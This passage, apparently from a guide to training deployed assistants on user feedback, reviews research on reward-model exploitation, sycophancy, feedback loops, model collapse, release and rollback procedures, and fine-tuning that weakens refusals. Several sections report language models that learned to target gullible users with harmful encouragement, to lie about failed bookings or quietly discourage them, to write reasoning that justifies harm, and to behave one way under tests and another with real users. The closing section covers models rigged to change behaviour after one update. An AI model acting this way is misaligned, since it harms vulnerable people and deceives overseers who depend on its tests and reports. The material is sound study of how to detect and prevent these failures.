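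*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar experience at Meta with its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engineers there track how often a reward model prefers a new version's answers to the old version's. For version 12, the reward model based on users' conversations preferred the new answers 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, while the one based on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, active users engaged with the chatbot 2.9% less. The training had exploited errors in the reward model based on users' conversations without pleasing the users it was supposed to represent.

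The engineers also tried predicting when users would press thumbs-up, but decided not to use the predictions directly in reinforcement learning. Users tend to skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the predictor scores long answers above questions. They also press it at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common, so the predictor rewards flattery. Meta now uses the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate training answers. However, its aim in this product is engagement, so even when a new version succeeds, that means only that people use it more.

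### Targeting the people who can be manipulated

Training on approval can produce worse behavior than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first controlled demonstration of this. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. In each round, they trained the model on the good and bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

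| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | An apparently successful booking | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A user who tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
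| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. That result alone is weak evidence about real users, because the researchers had designed the simulated ones to reward harm. In a further, more informative experiment in the therapy setting, most users were independent people who gave sensible ratings, and a minority were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in that group and to behave properly with everyone else. It did so even when the user descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

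Some invented figures help explain why so small a group is enough. Suppose encouragement raises the average rating by 0.4 with a vulnerable user and lowers it by 0.5 with anyone else. A model that treated everyone alike would change its average reward by

$$0.02 \times 0.4 - 0.98 \times 0.5 = -0.482,$$

so training would stamp the behaviour out. A model that can recognise the vulnerable users from what they write can encourage only them, and gains $0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.008$. The other 98% of users exert no pull against this, because their conversations go on as before.

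A manager looking at average satisfaction would see a tiny improvement. A random audit would reveal little more. Of 400 conversations, about eight would involve vulnerable users. If six of those eight contained a harmful answer, the auditor would report a rate of 1.5%, although the rate for vulnerable users would be 75%.

Standard tests missed the problem too. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and many scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared. The test questions contained none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

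The remedies they tried were disappointing. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so an operator relying on those scores would have overestimated the model's safety. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned instead to discourage people from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let these answers through because they looked harmless.

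Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When a model trained in the therapy setting had to write out its reasoning before answering, the text almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The same training also produced harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights. But all the models tested were old and small, and no real people took part. The evidence from OpenAI and Meta confirms that training on real users' approval can make a model more prone to flattery, cheerfulness and empty farewells, though it doesn't establish that a deployed model has singled out vulnerable people. Han and colleagues found that hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so an operator might check those uses first.

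### How much of the sycophancy comes from approval

Two papers from late 2026 dispute the usual explanation that models become sycophantic because people reward agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. It tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, adopted the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

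One of the largest increases came after preference training, in a final stage that used automatically checkable rewards. OLMo 3 adopted users' opinions 79.6% of the time after fine-tuning, 81.8% after preference training and 93.5% after the final stage. Random choice between the two options would give about 50%. The researchers also looked for an internal pattern associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. The four datasets that activated it most strongly were all for fine-tuning.

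This weakens the claim that approval creates sycophancy from nothing. It doesn't show what OpenAI's thumbs signal did, since these models learned from prepared pairs of answers, not from a stream of customer ratings. One of them, SmolLM3, already adopted users' opinions 91.8% of the time before preference training, which left little room for an increase on that test. Removing the approval signal will therefore not remove all the sycophancy, and a model that an operator rents will probably have some from the start.

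In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) question whether a model's deference depends on the user's approval at all. They gave GPT and Claude models exam questions along with a claim, from the user or another source, that supported a wrong answer. The models followed claims from both, and followed a credible source much more often than the user. The user's mistaken claim had about the same effect whether the models were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The researchers conclude that a model defers on facts mainly because it gives too much weight to whatever it has been told.

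Approval could still affect praise and emotional support, which the exam questions don't test. The two explanations may apply to different kinds of sycophancy.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Sycophancy continued after the GPT-4o rollback. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested gave people more reasons for their view than against it. This tendency has increased slightly since 2024, but the increase is too small to distinguish from chance. However, even the study's deliberately sycophantic chatbots did not polarise people's choices.

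Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement over five messages. Sycophancy rates ranged from 26.2% of scenarios (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred a version that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

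They also scored whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings and respected her choices, since an honest assistant can still treat people coldly. They then tried one system prompt that put accuracy first and another that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth.

| Model and prompt | Sycophantic | Cold, or distorts what the user said |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary prompt | 64.4% | 5.5% |
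| Accuracy prompt | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Balanced prompt | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary prompt | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy prompt | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Balanced prompt | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A system prompt can evidently have a large effect, which fits OpenAI's use of one as an emergency measure. The comparison unfairly favors the balanced prompt, though, because Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules.

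### Organised raters

The users discussed so far have rated answers sincerely, but some people rate answers in order to change the system for everyone else. Because ratings are sparse, a small group can have a large effect. Forty people who each pressed thumbs-down four times in a week would more than double the pharmacy's 148 weekly thumbs-down ratings.

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after a coordinated group got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of these messages only repeated what users had told it to say, so Tay is an example of hostile input more than of hostile ratings, but it still shows the risk of letting a system learn from strangers. An operator can limit the weight of any one account's ratings, investigate sudden bursts of ratings, and avoid using ratings for anything dangerous.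 Meta left adversarial examples in the data for its heart predictor and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them, which works only if that reward detects the harm.

### Assessing the remedies

OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight should help where people come to regret an answer. The woman who stopped taking her tablets, for example, may be less pleased with the assistant after a month. But long-term measures can favour the same behaviour as short-term ones, since a flattered user may well come back. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that a new user would still be active in the second week. Measuring long-term satisfaction also won't help with clause 14, since a parent who got a correct dose in April will still be glad of it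 in June.

Separate sycophancy tests seem clearly worthwhile, because their absence was the most obvious gap in OpenAI's process. The tests need long conversations and users who vary as real users do, including some who seem lonely or easily led. They should also stay out of training, like the pharmacy's 400 questions. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their judge's scores would learn to follow the judge's interpretation of ten rules.

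Capping the weight on approval is the simplest remedy and the easiest to misjudge. In the blood pressure example, a weight of 0.4 was safe until the assistant got a memory, so any cap needs to be rechecked on the combined model after each change. After version 12, Meta's engineers adopted a different kind of cap, which limits how often a new version beats the old one in the reward model's comparisons. They aim for about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. This win rate reflects the effect of all the changes together, although the figures come from one product and essentially one failure.

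Han and colleagues suggest making helpfulness a condition for counting approval, rather than adding the two scores together, but they didn't test this. If an answer had to score at least 0.75 on the primary reward before approval counted, the flattering answer about the tablets would lose however heavily approval was weighted. The pharmacy could do the same for children's doses by using approval only to choose among answers that comply with clause 14. But a reply such as "You're obviously a careful parent, so I'm sure the pharmacist can wait until Monday" might pass as a referral and earn a thumbs-up, so the condition works only as well as the primary reward detects that kind of flattery.

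Reducing sycophancy can also make a model less willing to accept a correction. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers in response to a suggestion, which was wrong for some questions and right for others. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus still followed it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Prompts that told models to resist the user also made them less responsive to other sources.

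The researchers found a partial explanation in two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported deference to users, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts, reference works and tools. The researchers found no consistent sign that the same weights control flattery or excessive emotional support, so reducing those may not have the same side effect.

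By contrast, all eight models tested by Pulipaka and colleagues changed position whenever the evidence called for it, even with the accuracy prompt. Their scenarios could include concrete evidence, such as a verified message from a colleague, while the sources in the exam questions often gave an answer without support. Models may respond well to strong evidence but still be poor at judging how far to trust an unsupported claim.

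The difference matters to an operator that updates its system through text. The pharmacy put clause 14 into the system prompt, and a model trained against sycophancy might conceivably follow new instructions less well too, though none of these studies tested that. The pharmacy should therefore rerun its 400 questions after any such training. It also needs pairs of questions in which a customer insists on something false in one version and a pharmacist's note corrects the assistant in the other. Suppose one candidate gives in to 10 of 100 false claims and accepts 60 of 100 valid corrections, while another gives in to 15 and accepts 93. If the pharmacy chose by sycophancy score alone, it would release the first, which ignores 40 of 100 valid corrections from its own pharmacists.

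## What builds up over many rounds of feedback

The GPT-4o update went wrong in a single release, and OpenAI's staff noticed within days. Other faults are too small to notice in one release and become serious only because each round of training starts from the result of the last. To find them, researchers need to run the cycle of feedback and retraining for a long time and test throughout, which they have rarely done.

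### A year of nightly training

In *Learning through Discernment*, Sirisilp Kongsilp follows small language models through 127 simulated runs, some a year long. In most runs, a model with 0.6 billion weights acted as a shopping assistant on WebShop, a simulated online shop. It received 30 requests a day, such as one for men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60, and had to search, click and buy. A simulated user reacted to each attempt.

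A judge then chose which attempts to train the model on. At night, the training program fine-tuned a small adapter on those attempts and replayed recent lessons from earlier days. Regular tests on 50 requests that were never used in training scored the model from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases matched the requests. Its score started at about 13.

The first experiment compared four judges with no training at all.

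| Judge | How it chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| User's stated verdict | Clear praise only, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | A review of its own steps | 27 |
| The model, with the user's words | The same review, plus the user's reaction | 23 |
| No training | None | 14 |

The model learned quickly when it judged itself, and by day 7 it averaged 55, not far behind the 62 it reached with the true outcome. By day 14, all nine self-judged runs had fallen below their day-7 scores, so an operator that stopped testing after a week would have thought the method worked.

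Kongsilp then did five year-long runs of the version that receives the user's words. The average peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three runs at zero. A single run judged by the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week to the end. Three other adapter designs, which either slowed the learning or froze earlier lessons, didn't prevent the decline.

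The scores mostly measure one skill, which is completing a purchase. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of the tests. After two weeks of lessons judged by the true outcome, it bought something in 99% of them, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the model had almost stopped buying. A subtler skill, such as judging which questions clause 14 covers, might improve and decay differently.

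### Polite failures and scarce lessons

No deployed assistant has access to the true outcome of everything it does, so Kongsilp built a separate small model to classify the user's reaction instead. This model did not see what the assistant had done, and its weights stayed fixed, so the assistant's training could not affect its classifications.

The first version kept working over two weeks with users who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made the users more realistic, and some gave up politely. After the assistant failed to buy any loafers, one wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second version of the feedback reader gave this its top score. Three of five runs each trained on one to three failures of this kind during the first night, and then collapsed to between 0 and 3.

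A rough calculation shows why this happened so fast. At first the model bought nothing in about 24 of its 30 daily attempts, and users gave up after about half of those. The reader misclassified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, which comes to about two false lessons on the first night. These runs had at most six lessons that night, so two false ones could be a large part of the training.

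The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. This cut the error to 1.0%, or about one false lesson every eight days at the starting rate. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the scores of the runs judged by the true outcome. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

The four good runs then got worse, falling from scores between 36 and 44 on day 30 to between 9 and 22 on day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp can't explain this. One possible cause is a shortage of lessons. Few users gave a clear verdict, so these runs had about two lessons a day, compared with 20 under the true outcome. But runs with the first version had even fewer lessons and kept most of their gains, though those runs lasted only two weeks. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome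 judge to two lessons a day to test whether the shortage is the cause.

Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons generally ended with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Excluding the runs judged by the true outcome weakens the correlation to −0.61.

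The first night gives better evidence because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 two-week runs that used a feedback reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never accepted any lessons.

### Thanks from customers who cannot check

WebShop's simulated users knew whether they had received the right product. In another experiment, the assistant handled customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company by changing records in a database. The simulated customers couldn't see the database, and they often thanked the assistant after it had charged the wrong card or missed a detail.

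The feedback reader correctly recognised users' thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as training examples were failures. Over three runs, the average success rate of a model with 1.7 billion weights dropped from 23% to 4% after 30 days.

The same model's overall score also fell, from 23% to 13%, when it was trained only on true successes. About three quarters of its training examples came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its retail score fell from 11% to 6%, and its score on telecom tasks, which it never trained on, fell from 32% to 10%. The tests were small and had no untrained run for comparison, so Kongsilp treats this narrowing as an observation to follow up.

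Like the airline's customers, a parent who thanks the pharmacy assistant for a dose usually can't check whether it's correct. The pharmacists can, but the answers they approve could still make unbalanced training data. If nine tenths of those answers are simple referrals for children's ibuprofen, the assistant might get worse at questions about adults' hay fever tablets. The pharmacy should therefore set a fixed share for each type of question in the training data.

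These results come from one author, two very small models, and simulated users. A larger model might judge its own work better. The judges also differed in how they affected training, because every judge except the true outcome triggered retries and extra training on those retries. Kongsilp wrote the third reader's instructions after seeing the second one fail, and they include an example almost identical to the give-up above. It is therefore unknown whether a commercial assistant would decay, or how fast. But an operator can guard against such a decline with little effort by repeating the same held-out test for months.

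### When the users change as well

Unlike the simulated shoppers, who wanted the same kind of thing all year, real people change their values, and an assistant they talk to every day may influence how. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) at Google DeepMind model this mathematically for personal assistants that continually update their picture of each user's values.

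Suppose a single scale measures how cautious people are about sharing medical details online. As data thefts become more common, the most sensible position on the scale, $E$, moves towards caution by $v$ at each step. The user's own position is $V$, and the assistant's estimate of it is $M$. Without random changes and the influence of other people, the model has two rules:

$$\Delta M = k(V - M),$$

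$$\Delta V = a(M - V) + w(E - V).$$

The assistant corrects its estimate of the user at rate $k$. The user learns from her surroundings at rate $w$. The assistant also pulls her towards its estimate with strength $a$, because it talks to her as if that estimate were correct.

After enough time, all three positions move at the same speed $v$ and the gaps between them stay constant. Setting $\Delta M = v$ in the first rule gives

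$$V - M = \frac{v}{k},$$

so the assistant trails the user by $v/k$. Setting $\Delta V = v$ in the second rule and substituting this gap gives $v = -a\,v/k + w(E - V)$, and therefore

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{a}{k}\right).$$

Tomašev and colleagues use continuous time and get the same result, written as $(a+k)v/(kw)$. The table shows the results for $v = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$.

| Pull on the user, $a$ | Assistant's learning rate, $k$ | Assistant behind the user | User behind her surroundings |
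|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Even modest influence from the assistant triples the user's lag, from 0.10 to 0.30, because it keeps drawing her back towards how she used to be. Updating the assistant's estimate ten times as fast removes most of that extra lag.

The formula implies that any influence does harm because the model only allows the assistant to pull the user towards her past. A real assistant might tell her about a recent data theft, which would raise $w$ and reduce her lag. The paper's appendix considers the opposite case, in which she learns about the world through an assistant that filters information using an outdated picture of her, and her lag grows further.

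There is some evidence that assistants act on outdated information about their users. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) collected reports of assistants using earlier conversations to question or alter what a user was now asking for, and reproduced the pattern with six models. In an experiment with 360 participants, some received a letter that suspended an arrangement instead of one that cancelled it. Of these, 75% sent the letter, including 11 who said their final intention was to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted instead, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent matched their wishes. The experiment measured what people did on one occasion, so it doesn't show that their values changed.

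### The trust trap

In the DeepMind model, people use the assistant more when it matches them more closely. The probability of use is $\exp(-\gamma(V-M)^2)$, where $V-M$ is the gap between the person and the assistant, and $\gamma$ sets how much that gap discourages use. With the paper's default $\gamma$ of 5 and a gap of 0.20, the probability is 82%.

That figure is the same in the table's first three rows, since the gap between user and assistant doesn't depend on $a$. A woman who is 0.70 behind her surroundings trusts the assistant as much as one who is 0.10 behind, because it agrees with both equally. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Sycophancy makes it worse by hiding part of the mismatch. If flattery halves the effect of the gap on a user's trust, the probability of use rises to 90%. A satisfaction survey would also miss how far user and assistant have both fallen behind,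 because it would only measure how well the assistant suits the user.

The researchers also simulated a sudden change in the environment. A population with $a = 0.1$ recovered quickly, while one with $a = 0.5$ stayed far behind and kept using its assistants heavily. They describe the second population as trapped, but the simulation stopped 120 steps after the change. With the paper's default rates, the equations imply that the gap halves about every 32 steps in the first population and every 89 steps in the second. Slow recovery may therefore explain at least part of why the second population looked trapped.

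If the environment depends on what people think, the lag can slow the change in norms. Suppose institutions move towards the population's average values at a rate of 0.05, with $k$ and $w$ as in the table's first two rows. If the assistants have no influence, norms then change at 67% of the speed that outside conditions would produce. If $a = 0.1$, they change at 40% of that speed. An operator that rewrites its specification to match users' opinions may therefore be matching opinions that its own assistant helped to keep where they were.

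Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence and update its estimate faster whenever its user falls behind. This works in their simulations, but it requires knowing where the environment is, which a real assistant would have to infer from indirect signs. Rapid updates could also make the system swing back and forth. The pharmacy can measure its assistant against clause 14, but it has no such standard for how cautious customers should be about their medical details.

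The model also assumes that people should follow every change in the environment. The paper acknowledges that holding on to older values might protect people when norms change for the worse, such as when human rights erode. Another simplification is that the assistant's pull on a user stays the same however little they use it, so users in the model cannot escape that pull by switching the assistant off.

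### One assistant and a whole population

A shared assistant may make its users more alike. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates 100 authors who write with help from a language model. The variety in their writing fell faster and further when the model's developers kept retraining it on the group's output than when the model stayed fixed. Tailoring the updates to individual authors preserved more variety, raising the final measure of variety from 0.057 to 0.171. Operators may face a trade-off, however, because personalisation that preserves differences between users could also tie each user to an outdated picture of them.

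Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population. In their mathematical model, one AI adviser and many users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes her own observations and tells the adviser what she believes. The adviser combines these beliefs and reports the result. Users treat this result as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same observations again each round.

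Suppose there are $n$ users, the adviser gives each user's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the adviser's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. Each pass from the users to the adviser and back multiplies the recycled confidence by $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is below 1, new observations eventually correct the group, but if it is above 1, the recycled confidence outgrows them and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 raise the product above 1. But people give less weight to each member of a large crowd than to a friend, so having millions of users isn't enough by itself to push an assistant over the threshold.

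Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with views on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority that read all their opinions and announced a summary. The opinions converged near one end of the scale on every topic. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court judge, had failed her own ideals by not retiring. Opinions on it began in two groups and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds.

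This shows that the loop can produce agreement under favourable conditions. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics. One model also played every role, so the extreme positions may partly reflect that model's biases.

### What real conversations show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a dataset of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts in users' messages, then measured how varied these were, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

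| Question | Result on the main measure |
|---|---|
| Did variety fall over time among GPT-4 users? | Yes |
| Did it fall over time among GPT-3.5 users? | No, it rose |
| Did the trend turn downward when the service switched to a new model version? | Yes, on all three dates with usable data |
| Did the most active 1% of users become less varied after version changes? | Probably, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.07$) |

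The third result is the strongest. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the service, would change the trend slowly, so a sudden change in trend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it. Five other measures gave broadly similar results, although one moved in the opposite direction at one switch. In the comparison of individual users, all six measures showed a decline, but only two were statistically significant.

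Even if the new versions caused the change, that wouldn't confirm the hypothesis that variety fell because OpenAI had trained those versions on what earlier users believed. A new version also differs in style, ability and how often it refuses requests, and any of these could change what people write about. The researchers don't know whether OpenAI trained on WildChat's conversations. They assume only that those conversations resemble ChatGPT conversations in general.

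*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), a separate study of the same service, examined how 7,955 users phrased their requests. Most settled into habits within a handful of sessions, and wordings they had used early on recurred 5 to 50 times as often as others. When people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again. The study concerns phrasing, not beliefs, and its data can't establish causes either. But it shows that users' behaviour can shift when the model changes for reasons unrelated to recycled opinions.

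Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure why variety dropped. They recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run. A company could train two versions of a model that differ only in whether they include recent user data, then randomly assign users to each. If variety fell only among users of the version trained on recent data, that would be much better evidence for the loop.

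### Model collapse and fresh human data

A better-known long-run problem is model collapse, in which a model deteriorates as developers train it on text from earlier models. *Context Collapse* (2026) divides this into an early stage, when rare material disappears, and a late stage, when the output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

Rare material disappears first because a sample can miss it, just as the pharmacy's audits can miss rare failures. Suppose the pharmacy retrains its assistant on a sample of 500 answers the assistant wrote, and one in a thousand of the assistant's answers gives the emergency number after a possible overdose. There is about a 61% chance that the sample contains no such answer. If the assistant then gives the number less often, the next sample is even more likely to miss it.

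Researchers disagree about how serious this is in practice. *Context Collapse* cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. According to *Position* (2025), errors grow without limit if each generation's output replaces the old data, but not if developers keep the old data and add to it.

Fresh human data can also help. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) proves that mixing it in at every round can prevent collapse in linear regression, a much simpler method than a language model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that the fresh data must be given enough weight, and that simply pooling it with synthetic data can be very inefficient. But *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that fresh or filtered data slows the decline in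 most experiments without stopping it, and that developers often can't obtain such data or tell it apart from AI-generated text.

In one of Kongsilp's runs, a model trained for 365 days on its own attempts, selected by their true outcome, and kept its score, while the models that judged themselves declined. Selecting by true outcome brings in information from outside the model, even when the model wrote every example. This was only one run on one narrow task, but it suggests that how well the examples are checked may matter more than who wrote them.

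For an operator, that check is usually a person, and people may no longer judge independently of the assistant. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that the usual remedies for model collapse assume a supply of human behaviour that AI has not yet influenced. Fresh human writing can keep a training set free of synthetic text, but it can't restore the independence of people who already rely on AI when they decide what to think. They admit that nobody yet knows how common this reliance is, and they point out that AI advice can also expose people to alternatives they would not have considered.

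The pharmacy can at least check whether this is happening to its own judges. A pharmacist who has read the assistant's referrals every week for a year may come to accept whatever it usually writes. The company could keep 100 conversations that she marked in April, mix them unlabelled into her work in December, and compare her two sets of verdicts. Suppose she found 12 breaches of clause 14 in April and finds 7 in the same conversations in December, although the clause has not changed. That shift in her marking would lower the assistant's measured violation rate by about 40% without any improvement in its answers. A second pharmacist who doesn't work with the assistant could mark the same 100 conversations to show which set of verdicts is closer to the clause.

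## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an update

In June the pharmacy chain fine-tunes its assistant for the first time since clause 14 came into force. Its filter has been stopping about 300 children's doses a week, and the company wants the model to write fewer of them. Engineers train it on 2,000 full referrals that pharmacists wrote or approved. The new version may well write fewer children's doses, but it may also have changed in ways nobody intended. The company therefore follows a fixed series of steps before releasing it to all customers.

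### The release procedure

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Old behaviour that the update has broken | Anything without a test | The engineer who runs them |
| Tests for the changed clause | Doses for under-16s, needless referrals | Wordings the pharmacist didn't think of | The pharmacist responsible for clause 14 |
| Expert use | Odd tone, flattery, faults late in a long conversation | Rare failures | Any of the experts |
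| Limited release | Failures that only real customers provoke | Slow harms, small changes in rare events | The engineer or pharmacist on duty |
| Monitoring | Rises in violations, complaints and blocked doses | Wrong answers that please the customer | The engineer or pharmacist on duty |
| Full release | Failures too rare to appear in a small group | Harm that takes months to show | A named release manager |
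| Rollback | Nothing new, but it ends the exposure | Harm already done | Anyone on duty, without asking first |

Regression tests check that an update has not broken behaviour that was previously correct. The pharmacy keeps 1,000 questions about everything else the assistant does, from opening hours to interactions between adults' medicines, and adds one after each incident. Engineers compare the old and new versions topic by topic, because a gain in one topic can hide a loss in another. They also ask each question several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

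These tests have to change when the standard does. Before 1 April, the pharmacy's collection included questions about children's doses, each with the correct figure in millilitres as the expected answer. Unless someone removes those questions, a version that follows clause 14 will fail them and a version that ignores it will pass. Whoever adds a clause to the specification should also retire the old tests that contradict it.

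The 400 questions for clause 14 can also become a poor test if engineers keep adjusting a prompt until it passes. They have then in effect fitted the prompt to those questions, and the score no longer predicts how the assistant will treat customers. The pharmacist can write 50 new questions for each release and keep them from the engineers until the final run.

Next, two pharmacists spend a day talking to the new version without a script. OpenAI released its April 2025 update despite its testers' doubts, so the pharmacists need the authority to halt a release. If either one objects, even just because the answers sound wrong, the release stops until someone has investigated the objection and replied in writing.

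The limited release then gives the new version to 5% of customers for at least a week, so that it covers nights and a weekend, when the shops are closed. The software picks these customers at random and keeps each customer on one version. Volunteers would be easier to find, but they may be more patient or curious than a parent with a sick child.

Staff decide in advance which results will end the trial, because a bad figure is easy to explain away once everybody is hoping to finish. Besides the random audit, they count how many doses the filter blocks for each version. This count requires no extra effort and should fall if the training worked.

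A 5% release involves only 10,000 conversations a week. A failure that occurs once in 20,000 conversations has about a 61% chance of not appearing in a given week of that release, but would occur about ten times a week after full release. Monitoring therefore has to continue once everyone has the update.

Rollback means withdrawing an update and returning users to an earlier version. The pharmacy has to return to the last version that passed the current tests, along with the system prompt and filter that went with it. A company that rents its model should also check how long the supplier will keep the old version available. Rollback does not help a customer who has already acted on a wrong answer, so staff need logs to find and contact her.

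### How harmless training weakens refusals

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, give the engineers a good reason to test more than clause 14, even though the June training data contains nothing dangerous. They fine-tuned three small models on four harmless datasets, one after another, covering general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. After each dataset, they gave the model requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and measured how often it complied.

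Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2.1% of the requests and LLaMA-3.1-8B with 3.2%. The table gives the average over the four stages of training, in percent.

| What the researchers trained on | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| All the data, with a penalty for departing from the original model | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| A random sample | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
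| Selected examples | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

The selection uses the gradient, which training computes for each example to determine how to change the weights. Its length,

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i; \theta) \rVert_2,$$

measures how strongly example $i$ pulls on the model. In each batch, the researchers discarded examples with an unusually high or low loss, and then kept the 20% whose gradient length was closest to the median.

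Examples with large gradients did the most damage. Many of them called for an answer of a word or two where the model would normally write several sentences. Training on them left the model closer to its pre-trained state, before it had learned to refuse anything. Bach and colleagues suggest that such examples reverse part of the safety training. Leaving them out helped much more than limiting the size of every gradient, which suggests that the harm comes from particular examples and not just from the size of the training steps.

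Selection didn't make the models noticeably worse at their new tasks. Average task scores rose from 54.2% to 58.1% for Qwen3 and were almost unchanged for LLaMA. On HarmBench, which includes more varied attacks, the LLaMA model's compliance rate fell from 27.8% to 5.0%. The method requires 51% more computation.

Even so, it recovered only part of the loss. Qwen2.5 still complied with harmful requests almost five times as often as before training, and the figures varied widely from one stage to the next. The penalty for departing from the original model had surprisingly little effect, given that it resembles the term Chen and colleagues recommend to preserve approved behaviour. A stronger penalty might have worked better, but an operator can't assume that such a penalty makes the tests unnecessary.

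These results support the pharmacy's choice to train on full referrals rather than one-word labels such as "refer". They also mean that an update about ibuprofen could weaken the assistant's refusal to help someone hoard sleeping tablets, so every update needs the whole set of tests.

### Models rigged to fail after one update

A model needs to be tested after an update, however thoroughly it was tested before. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of questioning can establish how a model will behave after its next training step. Two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still behave very differently after the same training.

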